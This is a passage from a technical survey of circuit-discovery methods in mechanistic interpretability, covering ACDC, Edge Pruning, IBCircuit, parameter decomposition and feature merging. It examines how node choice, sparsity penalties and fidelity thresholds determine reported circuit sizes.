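Because ACDC tests one edge at a time and never goes back, it can miss the circuit with the lowest total of divergence plus τ per edge. In a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, ACDC kept 34 of the 1,377 edges with τ at 0.095, and the divergence was 1.2. With τ at 0.005, it kept 258 edges and the divergence was 0.33. At the lower τ, the 258-edge circuit has a total of 0.33 + 0.005 × 258 = 1.62, but the 34-edge circuit would have a total of only 1.2 + 0.005 × 34 = 1.37.

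The threshold doesn't cap the total divergence either. If a thousand deletions each add 0.9τ to the divergence, ACDC makes all of them, and the total grows by 900τ.

The penalty does exclude irrelevant parts. Removing an edge that has no effect on the predictions doesn't increase the divergence, so ACDC deletes it at any positive τ. Conmy and colleagues checked this on a small transformer compiled from a known program, using single neurons as nodes. The circuit that ACDC returned contained only neurons that the program used.

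The outcome also depends on the performance metric. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC to maximise the logit difference, it didn't find the Negative Name Mover Heads at any threshold. Removing these heads raises the logit difference and also reduces the penalty on edges, so both parts of the objective favour dropping them. With the KL divergence, ACDC found them only at a very low threshold, and the circuit then also contained many heads that Wang and colleagues hadn't listed.

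### Edge Pruning and the relaxed count

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) optimise all the edges together in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*. They leave the network's weights unchanged and give every edge a mask z between 0 and 1. The receiving node gets z times the edge's normal signal plus (1 − z) times its corrupted signal, so z = 1 keeps the edge and z = 0 removes it. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to bring the circuit's predictions closer to the full model's.

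The number of retained edges is harder to optimise because it changes in whole steps and so has no useful gradient. During training, Edge Pruning draws each mask at random from a distribution controlled by a learned parameter. The distribution extends slightly below 0 and above 1, and Edge Pruning clips values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. It replaces the count of retained edges with the expected number of masks above zero, so an edge whose mask is above zero in 70% of draws counts as 0.7 of an edge. After training, a cut-off sets every mask to 0 or 1.

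The researcher sets a target sparsity t, which is the share of edges to remove. If s is the current sparsity, the training loss includes the term

λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

The target t rises gradually during training. The multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ also change, strengthening the penalty while the circuit falls short of the target. In a network with N edges, removing one edge raises s by 1/N, which lowers this term by about (λ₁ + 2λ₂(t − s))/N. This amount is the penalty for keeping an edge at that point in training, and it is the same for all N edges. Edge Pruning adjusts the penalty per edge to reach a roughly fixed number of edges, whereas ACDC fixes the penalty and lets it determine the number.

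A second set of masks can switch off a node's entire output, which removes every edge leaving the node. Bhaskar and colleagues added these masks because high sparsity was hard to reach without them. The penalty counts only the edge masks, so keeping a node does not itself increase the penalty.

The method finds much smaller circuits than earlier methods do. On a version of the indirect-object task with 30 templates, it matched the faithfulness of the next-best method with 2.65 times fewer edges. In CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges, it found circuits of roughly 1,500 edges (about 0.04%) that matched the model's performance on a logic task.

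### The same price for every edge

With either method, the penalty for an edge doesn't depend on what passes through it or on the size of the receiving node. In GPT-2 small, each edge carries a vector of 768 numbers, and the penalty is the same whether the receiving node responds to the whole vector or to a single direction in it. An edge into an MLP layer with 3,072 hidden neurons gets the same penalty as an edge into one attention head's query.

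A sparsity penalty also counts an edge only once when it serves two purposes. In the Python model, head 4 in layer 1 does two jobs at different token positions. Researchers who studied the model by hand could tell them apart. Conmy and colleagues used nodes that cover all positions, and they note that ACDC's output alone can't separate the two jobs.

Their comparison of ACDC with causal scrubbing shows most clearly that ACDC doesn't penalize precision. ACDC considers only two hypotheses about a node: either it doesn't matter, so its value can come from the corrupted sentence, or it matters by having "a unique value for each possible input". ACDC can't test anything in between, such as the hypothesis that only the sign of the output matters. Each retained node therefore gets the most detailed description possible, with no added penalty.

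In the pigeon network, for example, the circuits {v} and {b₂} both have a total penalty of τ, although v transmits the exact shade and b₂ transmits only whether the target is red.

### How the price removes a working branch

A penalty per edge also removes working parts that other parts can replace. In the network with two chains joined by OR, the penalty is 2τ for keeping both edges into the OR and τ for keeping one, while the divergence is zero in both cases. A better search wouldn't fix this, because omitting one edge lowers the sum of the divergence and the penalty.

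Conmy and colleagues confirmed this with a one-layer transformer in which an MLP computes the OR of two heads. ACDC deleted the first head it tested and kept the other, so the order of testing determined which head remained.

Chen and colleagues extended the analysis by sorting the edges that enter a node into AND gates, OR gates and ADDER gates, in which each edge makes its own contribution. They measured how much pairs of edges of each kind affect GPT-2 small's predictions on the indirect-object task, using the KL divergence:

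| Gate | Effect with both edges | Effect with one edge | Loss from deleting one edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0.46 to 0.48 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0.29 to 0.33 |

Suppose the penalty is 0.1 per edge. Deleting one OR edge reduces the penalty by 0.1 and the effect by only 0.01, so the search deletes it. The other OR edge then accounts for the remaining effect of 0.27, so the search keeps it. It also keeps both AND edges and both ADDER edges.

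Chen and colleagues derive the same pattern in general. The smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every AND edge, every ADDER edge and one edge from each OR gate. To do as well as possible on their completeness test, which knocks the whole circuit out of the model, the smallest circuit instead needs every OR edge, every ADDER edge and one edge from each AND gate.

The figures for AND also show how ACDC can miss a circuit that scores better under the sparsity penalty. The two edges have a joint effect of 0.50 and add a penalty of 2τ, so removing both improves the score whenever τ is above 0.25. But ACDC tests the edges separately, and deleting either one loses at least 0.46, so it keeps both until τ reaches about 0.46. Edge Pruning adjusts all the masks together and can drop the pair. This may be why Chen and colleagues found that AND edges made up a smaller share of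 Edge Pruning's circuits than of ACDC's.

Their remedy keeps the sparsity penalty unchanged and adds a second measure of performance. The usual test inserts corrupted signals into a normal run, while the added test inserts normal signals into a corrupted run. In the added test, restoring either edge into an OR node is enough to recover the node's output, so both edges have a visible effect. The combined method sums the divergences from the two tests.

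Chen and colleagues ran the completeness test on 1,000-edge circuits in GPT-2 small, measuring accuracy on the indirect-object task. Lower accuracy means the circuit contained more of what the model uses. They also tested edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every edge from gradients and keeps the edges with the largest estimates.

| Search method | Accuracy after removal, usual test | Accuracy after removal, combined test |
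|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 40% | 33% |
| Edge Pruning | 32% | 26% |
| Edge attribution patching | 39% | 26% |

Edge attribution patching improves most because its usual version scores each edge with all the others intact, so it misses both edges of an OR gate. For ACDC and Edge Pruning, the combined test improved completeness with little change in faithfulness.

The combined test also made the circuits more consistent. Chen and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits disagreed. On the indirect-object task, pairs of 5,000-edge circuits from Edge Pruning disagreed on about 510 more edges under the usual test than under the combined one. The difference was 127 edges for ACDC and 15 for edge attribution patching. A circuit found with the usual test can therefore reflect a somewhat arbitrary choice among parts that do the same job.

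### Charging for neurons as well as blocks

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, put masks on nodes of several sizes at once. A block, meaning the whole attention or MLP part of a layer, has a mask. So does each attention head and each neuron. If the search removes a block or head, everything inside it goes too. The loss is

(1 − λ)(faithfulness loss + task loss) + λ × (relaxed count of retained nodes)

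The faithfulness loss is the KL divergence from the full model. The task loss is positive unless the right answer's logit exceeds the wrong answer's by a set margin. The coefficient λ weights the penalty and ranges from 0.7 to 0.95 in the experiments.

If the penalty simply counted masks, the 55,296 masks for neurons would far outweigh the 168 masks for blocks and heads. Haider and colleagues therefore scale the penalty to between 0 and 1 within each level, then rescale it across levels. If every level ends up with equal weight, as this description suggests, the penalty for a node depends on how many others share its level. The table gives the implied penalties for GPT-2 small, relative to that for one hidden MLP neuron. "Attention neurons" and "MLP output neurons" are the individual numbers in the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks.

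| Level | Number of masks | Implied price of one node |
|---|---|---|
| Attention blocks | 12 | 3,072 |
| MLP blocks | 12 | 3,072 |
| Attention heads | 144 | 256 |
| Attention neurons | 9,216 | 4 |
| MLP hidden neurons | 36,864 | 1 |
| MLP output neurons | 9,216 | 4 |

The penalty on an MLP block's own mask then equals the total penalty on its 3,072 hidden neurons. Keeping the block but dropping half of its neurons also lowers the penalty, which would not happen if the penalty were applied per edge.

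Haider and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in GPT-2 small. One was the indirect-object task. In another, the model should complete a war's end year so that it falls after the start year. In the last, it should follow "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" with "he".

| Task | Heads kept, of 144 | MLP blocks kept, of 12 | MLP hidden neurons kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 34 | 6 | 9,735 (26%) | 95.8% |
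| Gendered pronoun | 32 | 3 | 3,291 (9%) | 98.4% |
| Later year | 9 | 6 | 3,366 (9%) | 99.2% |

Edge Pruning kept all 12 MLP blocks on every task. This is partly because Haider and colleagues count a block as kept if it has any remaining connection, and partly because the sparsity penalty does not depend on what is inside a block.

The multi-granular circuits are smaller by some measures but not others. On the indirect-object task, the multi-granular circuit has 34 heads, compared with 82 for Edge Pruning, but it has up to 6.3% of the edges, compared with 5.2%. The 6.3% figure assumes that every remaining node is connected to every other. The multi-granular circuit also has a higher KL divergence, 0.47 compared with 0.17. When Haider and colleagues added a round of edge pruning to a similar circuit, its share of edges fell from 6.6% to 2.9%.

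Masks on neurons can remove needless precision if separate neurons encode the unneeded distinctions, as with the binary digits in the pigeon network. But masks can't simplify the neurons that remain, because at the end of training each neuron passes on either its exact activation or the corrupted one.

### Charging for information

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, use a penalty that comes closer to charging for precision. It is based on the information bottleneck, a principle for finding a summary that retains what is needed to predict a target and as little else as possible. Their loss adds two terms:

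divergence from the full model + β × (upper bound on the information the circuit retains about the full model)

The information here is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. To control it, Bian and colleagues add noise to each node's output h:

noisy output = w × h + (1 − w) × noise

Each node has one learned weight w between 0 and 1, and a version of the method for edges gives each edge a weight instead. A weight near 1 preserves the output h almost exactly, while a weight near 0 replaces it with noise that has the same mean and variance as h. Because the noise replaces corrupted activations during training, researchers don't have to design corrupted sentences for the search.

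The published formula for the penalty takes the logarithm of a negative number, presumably because of a misprint. With the sign corrected, a single component with a one-number output has an average penalty of

−ln(1 − w) − w(1 − w)

This is 0 at w = 0, about 0.44 at w = 0.5, 2.2 at w = 0.9 and 4.6 at w = 0.99. It grows without limit as w approaches 1. Unlike a count, it therefore increases as a node's output is transmitted more precisely.

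However, a single weight can't separate the distinctions that matter from those that don't. In the pigeon network, the difference between shades 3 and 4 decides whether the network pecks, while the difference between shades 6 and 7 has no effect. Noise on the shade number blurs both differences equally, so the search can't keep the first one clear without also incurring a penalty for keeping the second one clear. A penalty that favoured "red" over the exact shade would need a way to merge shades 4 to 7 while keeping them apart from shade 3.

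The final circuit also omits the information about precision. Bian and colleagues rank the nodes or edges by weight and keep the top k, where the researcher chooses k. When they evaluate the circuit, the retained parts pass on their exact signals, so a node with a weight of 0.6 is treated the same as one with a weight of 0.99 if both are kept.

IBCircuit had mixed results against ACDC on nodes and did better than ACDC on edges. With attention heads as nodes, it recovered more of the known indirect-object circuit than ACDC did, but less of the known circuit for the later-year task. On that task, it matched ACDC when circuits had more than about 70 heads and did worse when they had few. With edges, it had better task performance and lower divergence than ACDC on both tasks. The node comparison may be somewhat unfair to ACDC, because ACDC was designed for edges and Bian and colleagues had to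 derive node scores from it.

They also compared their penalty with a relaxed count, with the rest of the method unchanged. On the later-year task, the count did about as well for circuits with fewer than 20 heads and clearly worse for larger ones. This suggests that penalizing information can help the search choose better parts, even though the finished circuit is still a list of parts.

### Charging for the complexity of a component

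All these methods start with components that the network's architecture provides. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) instead tries to find the components by splitting up the network's weights. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, treats all the weights as one long vector θ and looks for components P₁, P₂ and so on that add up to θ. Each component can include weights from many heads, neurons and layers.

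The method trains the components to meet three demands:

- **Faithfulness.** The components should sum to the original weights. This is stricter than the faithfulness of a circuit, which concerns only behaviour, because different weights can produce the same behaviour.
- **Minimality.** As few components as possible should be needed for any one input. For each input, the method estimates how much every component contributes, adds up only the top few, and trains the resulting network to give the same output as the original.
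- **Simplicity.** Each component should involve as little computational machinery as possible. The ideal penalty is the total rank of the weight matrices in the active components. A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions it responds to. Because rank changes in whole steps, the method uses a smooth substitute.

Without the simplicity demand, one large component would be a perfect solution, the counterpart, in weights, of the one-node circuit. If P₁ is the whole network and every other component is zero, the components sum to the original weights, so the faithfulness loss is zero. P₁ alone gives exactly the right output on every input, so the minimality loss is also zero. No decomposition can use fewer than one active component unless the network does nothing.

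The simplicity penalty changes the result. Suppose a network has one rank-100 weight matrix that contains 100 separate rank-1 mechanisms, and each input uses three of them.

| Decomposition | Active components per input | Total rank of active components |
|---|---|---|
| The whole matrix as one component | 1 | 100 |
| One component per mechanism | 3 | 3 |
| 100 arbitrary rank-1 pieces, all needed for every input | 100 | 100 |

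Counting active components favours the first row, while total rank favours the second. Simple components aren't enough either, because those in the third row are as simple as possible but don't match what the network uses on any particular input.

Braun and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models with small errors. One of the models computes more functions than it has neurons, so no list of neurons could have separated those functions. The original method was hard to scale, partly because every component is as large as the network.

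*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduces this burden by splitting each weight matrix into rank-1 subcomponents. This rules out the one-large-component solution, because no single subcomponent can hold a whole matrix of higher rank. The number of active subcomponents also equals the sum of their ranks, so a penalty on that number includes the simplicity penalty. The method learns how important each subcomponent is for each input and tests the unimportant ones by removing random amounts of them.

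*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random removals with ones chosen to do the most damage, and applies the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The output should stay the same however much of each unimportant piece remains, in any combination. These removals would expose the cancelling pairs in the six-node XOR network, but they wouldn't restore the missing branch of an OR.

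The requirement can also rule out some needless distinctions. Suppose a network detects red through a single weight of 1, and we try to split this into a "scarlet" piece and a "crimson" piece. If each piece has to produce the full signal alone on targets of its own shade, each needs a weight of 1, and the two would sum to 2 instead of the original 1. The split fails because the network doesn't treat the two shades differently. In their experiments, Bushnaq and colleagues found less splitting of this kind than with transcoders, which explain a network through learned features that approximate its layers.

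Penalizing rank or the number of active pieces doesn't limit how precisely we describe the signal a piece carries. If the pigeon network transmits the shade as a single number, the weight that reads it has rank 1, and the penalty is the same whether we describe the signal as "the exact shade" or as "red or not".

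## How the choice of nodes changes the component count

The indirect-object circuit makes up 18% or 1.1% of GPT-2 small, depending on the choice of nodes. If the nodes are attention heads, the circuit contains 26 of the model's 144. Wang and colleagues report 1.1% because they count each head at each token position as a separate node, and the circuit uses each head at only one position. The 1.1% implies an average sentence of about 16 tokens. In sentences twice that long, the same 26 heads would make up about 0.6% of the nodes.

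Both figures leave out the MLP layers. The task depends on these layers as a group, although knocking out any single one after the first does little harm. If we count all 12 as part of the circuit, it has 38 of 156 components, or 24%.

We can also count connections. A head can pass information only to heads in later layers, which allows 9,504 connections between GPT-2 small's heads. Of these, 295 run between two heads in the circuit. The circuit diagram includes only 88 of those, because it links the classes in a fixed order: Previous Token Heads to Induction Heads, Induction and Duplicate Token Heads to S-Inhibition Heads, and S-Inhibition Heads to the three kinds of name mover.

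| What we count | In the circuit | In the model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 38 | 156 | 24% |
| Heads | 26 | 144 | 18% |
| Connections between heads, if we keep all those within the circuit | 295 | 9,504 | 3.1% |
| Heads at one token position | 26 | About 2,400 | 1.1% |
| Connections between heads, if we keep only those in the diagram | 88 | 9,504 | 0.9% |

### Nodes, edges and positions

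Saying which heads belong to a circuit is a different claim from saying which connections do. If we knock out only the heads outside the circuit, all 295 connections between the remaining heads stay in place, including some that aren't in the diagram, such as those that run directly from the Previous Token Heads to the Name Movers.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that Wang and colleagues described their circuit by its edges but tested it by its nodes. The node test recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues knocked out every edge outside the described circuit, the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit typically favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model does. Presumably some of the omitted edges work against the correct name. Both tests use the same 26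 heads, so we can't tell from the head count whether a study tested the circuit's nodes or its edges.

Ignoring token positions consistently lowered the scores of the indirect-object circuit but raised those of the circuit that completes Python documentation. The Python circuit was originally described with specific positions for its parts but tested without them. When Miller and colleagues kept each part only at its specified positions, the circuit's scores fell sharply, which suggests that the heads also contribute significantly at positions the description leaves out.

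Automated searches often ignore positions, so an edge is either in the circuit at every token or not in it at all. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, identify two errors that can result when a search adds up an edge's scores across positions:

- **Cancellation.** An edge that scores +100 at one token and −100 at another gets a total of zero, so the search may drop it.
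- **Overestimation.** An edge that scores 10 at each of ten tokens beats one that scores 80 at a single token, even though no other edge matters as much at any one position.

On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, allowing scores to cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the edges ranked in the top 1%. Ranking edges by their largest score at any position, instead of the sum, changed 17.5%. Repeating the same ranking on different subsets of the data changed less than 4%.

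Their position-aware search scores each edge separately at each position. On the task of completing a war's end year, it matched the faithfulness of the usual search with "orders-of-magnitude fewer edges". The sizes seem to count an edge once for every position it occupies. In a twelve-token sentence, an edge that matters at one position would then add one to the size of a position-aware circuit and at least twelve to the size of a circuit found by the usual search. Some of the reduction would disappear if we counted each distinct edge only once.

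The reduction still adds useful detail, because it removes edges from positions where they do nothing. But the researcher has to decide what counts as a position. Sentences differ in length, so Haklay and colleagues divide them into labelled spans and treat each span as one position. For example, "War" and "Black Plague" can both fill the subject span.

How a sentence is divided into spans affects the resulting circuits. In the task with years, the human-designed spans separate the first two digits of the start year from the last two. A language model that designed spans without information about the network put all four digits together. Circuits based on its spans were less faithful than those based on the human-designed spans at small sizes and more faithful at larger ones. On the indirect-object task in Llama-3-8B, automatically designed spans did slightly better than those researchers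 had designed for GPT-2 small. The best way to divide a sentence may therefore depend on the network as well as the task.

### Neurons and learned features

Heads and neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes circuits built from them hard to read. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) therefore used features learned by sparse autoencoders as nodes. An autoencoder's dictionary is the full set of features it learns. These features are usually easier to interpret than neurons, and researchers have often assumed that they also give smaller circuits.

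Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits built from neurons can be about as small as those built from features. They used a benchmark from Marks and colleagues in which a model has to match a verb to its subject, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". In Llama 3.1 8B, they ranked nodes by their estimated effect, kept the top k and replaced the rest with their means. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness.

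Earlier comparisons favoured features over neurons partly because they treated the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as the neurons. The layer computes that output by mixing a set of hidden activations, then adds it to the residual stream. Using the hidden activations as neurons instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the network applies a nonlinear function to each hidden activation separately, which encourages each one to carry its own information. The network does not apply such a function to the output coordinates.

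Changing how the nodes were ranked closed the rest of the gap. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages a node's estimated effect over several steps between two inputs. The replacement makes one backward pass through a simplified version of the network. The circuits got smaller even though the network, the nodes and the knockout stayed the same. A published count is therefore only an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit, since a better search may find a smaller one.

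Using features also introduces an error that using neurons does not, because a dictionary reproduces a layer's activity only approximately. In the comparison, the circuit could include this error as a node. That node counts as one component, like any feature, although it represents everything the dictionary missed.

A circuit with few neurons can have many edges, so whether it seems small can depend on which of the two we count. When Arora and colleagues pruned the edges among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness.

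### Why a feature count depends on the dictionary

The researcher chooses how many features a dictionary has. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, argue that enlarging the dictionary does not produce a definitive list of nodes, because larger dictionaries do more than add features that smaller ones missed. They trained a second autoencoder on the features of a first one and found that features from a large dictionary often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. Features are therefore not indivisible units, and Leask and colleagues recommend either looking for such units in another way or choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

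Suppose a small dictionary for the pigeon network has one feature for red, while a larger one has a feature for each of the eight shades. The circuit needs one feature with the small dictionary and four with the larger one, one for each shade of red. All four pass the minimality test, because removing any of them makes the network miss one shade in eight. The larger circuit is needlessly precise, but it has no irrelevant part that the test could remove.

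On a single target, however, both circuits have one active feature. A larger dictionary can even give a smaller count for one input. If it has a feature for "dark red", it needs one feature where the smaller dictionary needs two, "dark" and "red". As the dictionary grows, the feature count for one prompt can therefore fall while the count for a whole set of prompts rises.

### Networks trained to have small circuits

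All the circuits so far come from networks that nobody trained to be easy to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and made them easier to interpret by forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to only a few others.

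They then looked for the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. Each node was very small, either a single neuron, a single channel within an attention head, or a single place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each edge was one nonzero weight. The search deleted nodes by fixing them at their mean while keeping the task loss, a measure of prediction error, at a set target.

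At any given loss, the circuits in a sparse model had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that was about as good at predicting code. The nodes, the knockout and the required performance were the same for both models, so the difference reflects the networks themselves. Using a sparse model doesn't make the dense model's circuits any smaller, and sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than dense models of similar ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in a dense model.

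Even in these networks, pruning missed some superfluous nodes. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three circuits, partly to delete leftover nodes that had a negligible effect on the loss.

Gao and colleagues also found redundancy that deletion alone couldn't remove. One circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention layer writes the nesting depth to a channel of the residual stream, and the next attention layer adds a very similar signal to the same channel. Deleting the second signal leaves the total too weak, so they also scaled up the first, in effect merging the two nodes into one. Their automated search couldn't do this because it could only keep or delete a node. The simplified circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but it leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that the search had kept.

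Gao and colleagues warn that merging nodes can hide real structure, so they checked whether the second signal carried anything new. Replacing it with a scaled copy of the first raised the model's general prediction loss by 0.0007, while removing it raised the loss by 0.004. The copy preserves most, but not all, of what the second signal contributes.

They also directly tested how much precision the nodes need, which few circuit studies do. They restricted every node in a circuit to two values, one low and one high, and measured how much worse the circuit performed. If a circuit performs just as well under this restriction, the exact values are needless detail. The restricted circuits often still worked, though the results were noisy and some nodes clearly needed more than two values. One node in the bracket circuit has three values, which represent being outside a list, inside one list, or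 inside a nested list.

With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but generally made it harder to restrict the nodes to two values. So the models with the fewest edges per circuit tended to have nodes whose exact values mattered more, a kind of detail we could easily miss if we judged simplicity by size alone.

### Merging the nodes that pruning leaves

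Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in 2025, show how a language model arrives at one answer. The nodes are learned features active on the prompt, and the edges estimate how much each feature influences the others. Researchers prune the features with little influence, then sort the rest by hand into groups with similar meanings, called supernodes. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) says this can take one to two hours per graph.

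Arora and colleagues did something similar with neurons. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Pruning left 257 neurons. They picked 23 that had especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

The circuit can be counted as having 257, 23 or 6 components. The first count depends on the pruning threshold, and the second on which descriptions the researchers found meaningful. Only the third, which counts groups, is close to the level at which they explain the model's answer. They checked the groups by strengthening or suppressing each one, and could change the model's top prediction with five of the six.

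Pruning alone can't reduce the count from 257 to 6. In the group for Dallas, one neuron responds mainly to Houston and another to various places in Texas. If both influence the answer, a search that only deletes nodes may keep both, even if the difference between them doesn't matter. Merging them fixes this, as it does for a node split into halves. Researchers do this merging by hand after pruning, which is good evidence that pruning leaves unnecessary precision.

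Merging can also remove too much detail. By Woodward's test for separate causes, neurons that researchers can suppress one at a time should be merged only if they work through the same pathway. Two neurons are good candidates if they get the same information from the same words and push the answer in the same direction, but similar descriptions alone may not be enough.

### Automating the merging

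Later methods automate the grouping. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) assigns each feature a role and names it after a word, usually the one on which the feature is most active, then merges features with the same role and name.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons by what they do, which is closer to Woodward's condition. It estimates how much each input word contributes to a neuron's activity and how much that neuron contributes to each likely next word. Two neurons count as similar only if they match on both, so neurons that respond to the same words but have opposite effects on the answer are kept apart.

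The researcher still has to choose the number of groups. For the questions about state capitals, Arora and colleagues chose 64 after finding that 16 gave less cohesive groups, but their measures don't determine a correct number. Silencing most of the 64 groups one at a time had little effect on the model's top answers, though silencing the group for Dallas and Texas lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%. Many of the groups might fail a minimality test that removes one group at a time, although other groups could be compensating for the loss.

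Patel and colleagues give a language model descriptions of the features and ask it to group them at a level of detail that suits the prompt. For the Dallas question, it might merge the features for neighbouring southern states but keep Texas separate. This comes close to satisfying proportionality, since the difference between Texas and the other states affects the answer, while the differences among the others may not.

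They compared the results with human groupings of 15 graphs from Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. The table gives averages per graph.

| Who formed the groups | Features grouped | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 33.7 | 6.6 |
| Language model, shown the top 50 features | 26.9 | 7.1 |
| Language model, shown the top 100 | 48.5 | 7.1 |
| Language model, shown the top 200 | 88.5 | 8.1 |
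| Language model, shown all features | 207.5 | 8.3 |

The number of grouped features rises almost eightfold, while the number of groups barely changes. The group count therefore seems to depend more on how coarsely the annotator sorts the features than on how many remain after pruning. Skipping a final step in which the language model merges equivalent groups raised the average number of groups from 8.3 to 11.1.

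The groups are useful, since the method found one for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. However, Patel and colleagues mainly scored the groups by whether another language model could recognise their members from a description, which doesn't test whether the level of detail is right. On arithmetic questions, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier research had found. Automation saves the hours of sorting, but researchers still have to judge how much to merge when they choose the number of groups or write the instructions.

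### When a comparison of sizes is meaningful

Circuit sizes from different studies are rarely comparable as published. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven studies and recorded six choices for each, including the type of node, whether the test removes nodes or edges, the replacement value and the treatment of token positions. No two studies matched on all six.

The replacement value alone can change the correct number of edges. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that calculates the proportion of letters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resampling leaves that information intact, so the circuit doesn't need the edge, but setting the edge to zero destroys it and makes the edge necessary.

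Conmy and colleagues defined the correct circuit by replacing activations with zeros but searched for it using resampled values, and their searches appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both steps and tested edges in every search, all three search methods found exactly the correct circuit.

Two circuits should therefore use the same kind of node and the same knockout if we judge which is simpler by counting their parts. They should also be equally faithful, since a circuit can usually be made smaller by making it less faithful. The comparison between sparse and dense transformers, which found a 16-fold difference, comes close to meeting these conditions.

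The comparison between neurons and learned features changes the nodes but holds the knockout and the faithfulness fixed. It can show how concentrated a behaviour is in each set of nodes, which helps a researcher decide where to look. But 200 neurons and 200 features are not necessarily equally detailed explanations, because a feature may distinguish shades of red that a neuron responds to in the same way, or the reverse.

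## How fidelity thresholds set the size of a circuit

Even with the nodes and the knockout fixed, a circuit's size depends on how closely the circuit has to match the full model and how much a component has to matter before it counts.

### One bar for the circuit, another for each part

A whole-circuit threshold is the lowest acceptable agreement between a circuit and the full model. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) write in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that researchers usually rank a network's edges by importance and keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target, generally at least 80% faithfulness. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, a circuit instead passes if its accuracy is at most a tolerance ε below the full model's.

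A component threshold, such as the 1% cutoff for the indirect-object heads or ACDC's τ, sets the smallest effect a part can have and still be included in the circuit.

The two can give very different circuits. Suppose heads' contributions are additive. In network A, one head supplies 80% of the performance and twenty others supply 1% each. In network B, a hundred heads supply 1% each.

| Threshold | Circuit in A | Circuit in B |
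|---|---|---|
| The circuit reaches 80% | 1 head | 80 heads |
| The circuit reaches 95% | 16 heads | 95 heads |
| Each head supplies at least 0.5% | 21 heads | 100 heads |
| Each head supplies at least 2% | 1 head | No heads |

Like ACDC's τ, a component threshold doesn't control the circuit's total fidelity. In network B, raising it from 0.5% to 2% removes the whole circuit. A whole-circuit threshold guarantees the total fidelity but doesn't determine which heads to keep, since any 80 of the 100 would meet it.

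A component's measured effect also depends on whether later components can compensate for changes to it. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, scored the indirect-object heads in GPT-2 small in two ways. With the rest of the network running freely, the Backup Name Movers scored 0.74 and the Name Movers 0.14. When the researchers held later components at their normal values to prevent compensation, the Name Movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. A threshold of 0.65 would therefore keep only the backups under the first measure and only the Name Movers under the second.

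### Faithfulness against size

If we add edges to a circuit in order of importance and measure faithfulness as we go, we get a curve of faithfulness against circuit size. A whole-circuit threshold selects one point on this curve. Elimadi (2026) shows in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* how much the choice of point can matter.

Elimadi trained two copies of GPT-2 small further on the same text, one with ordinary training and the other with adversarial training, which also includes inputs altered to make the model fail. Both still solved more than 99% of the indirect-object sentences. The table shows how many of the 32,491 edges each needed.

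| Faithfulness required | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The ordinary model's circuit grows from about 3% of the network at 85% faithfulness to about half at 95%. Elimadi tested only a coarse grid of sizes, so the true figures may be somewhat lower.

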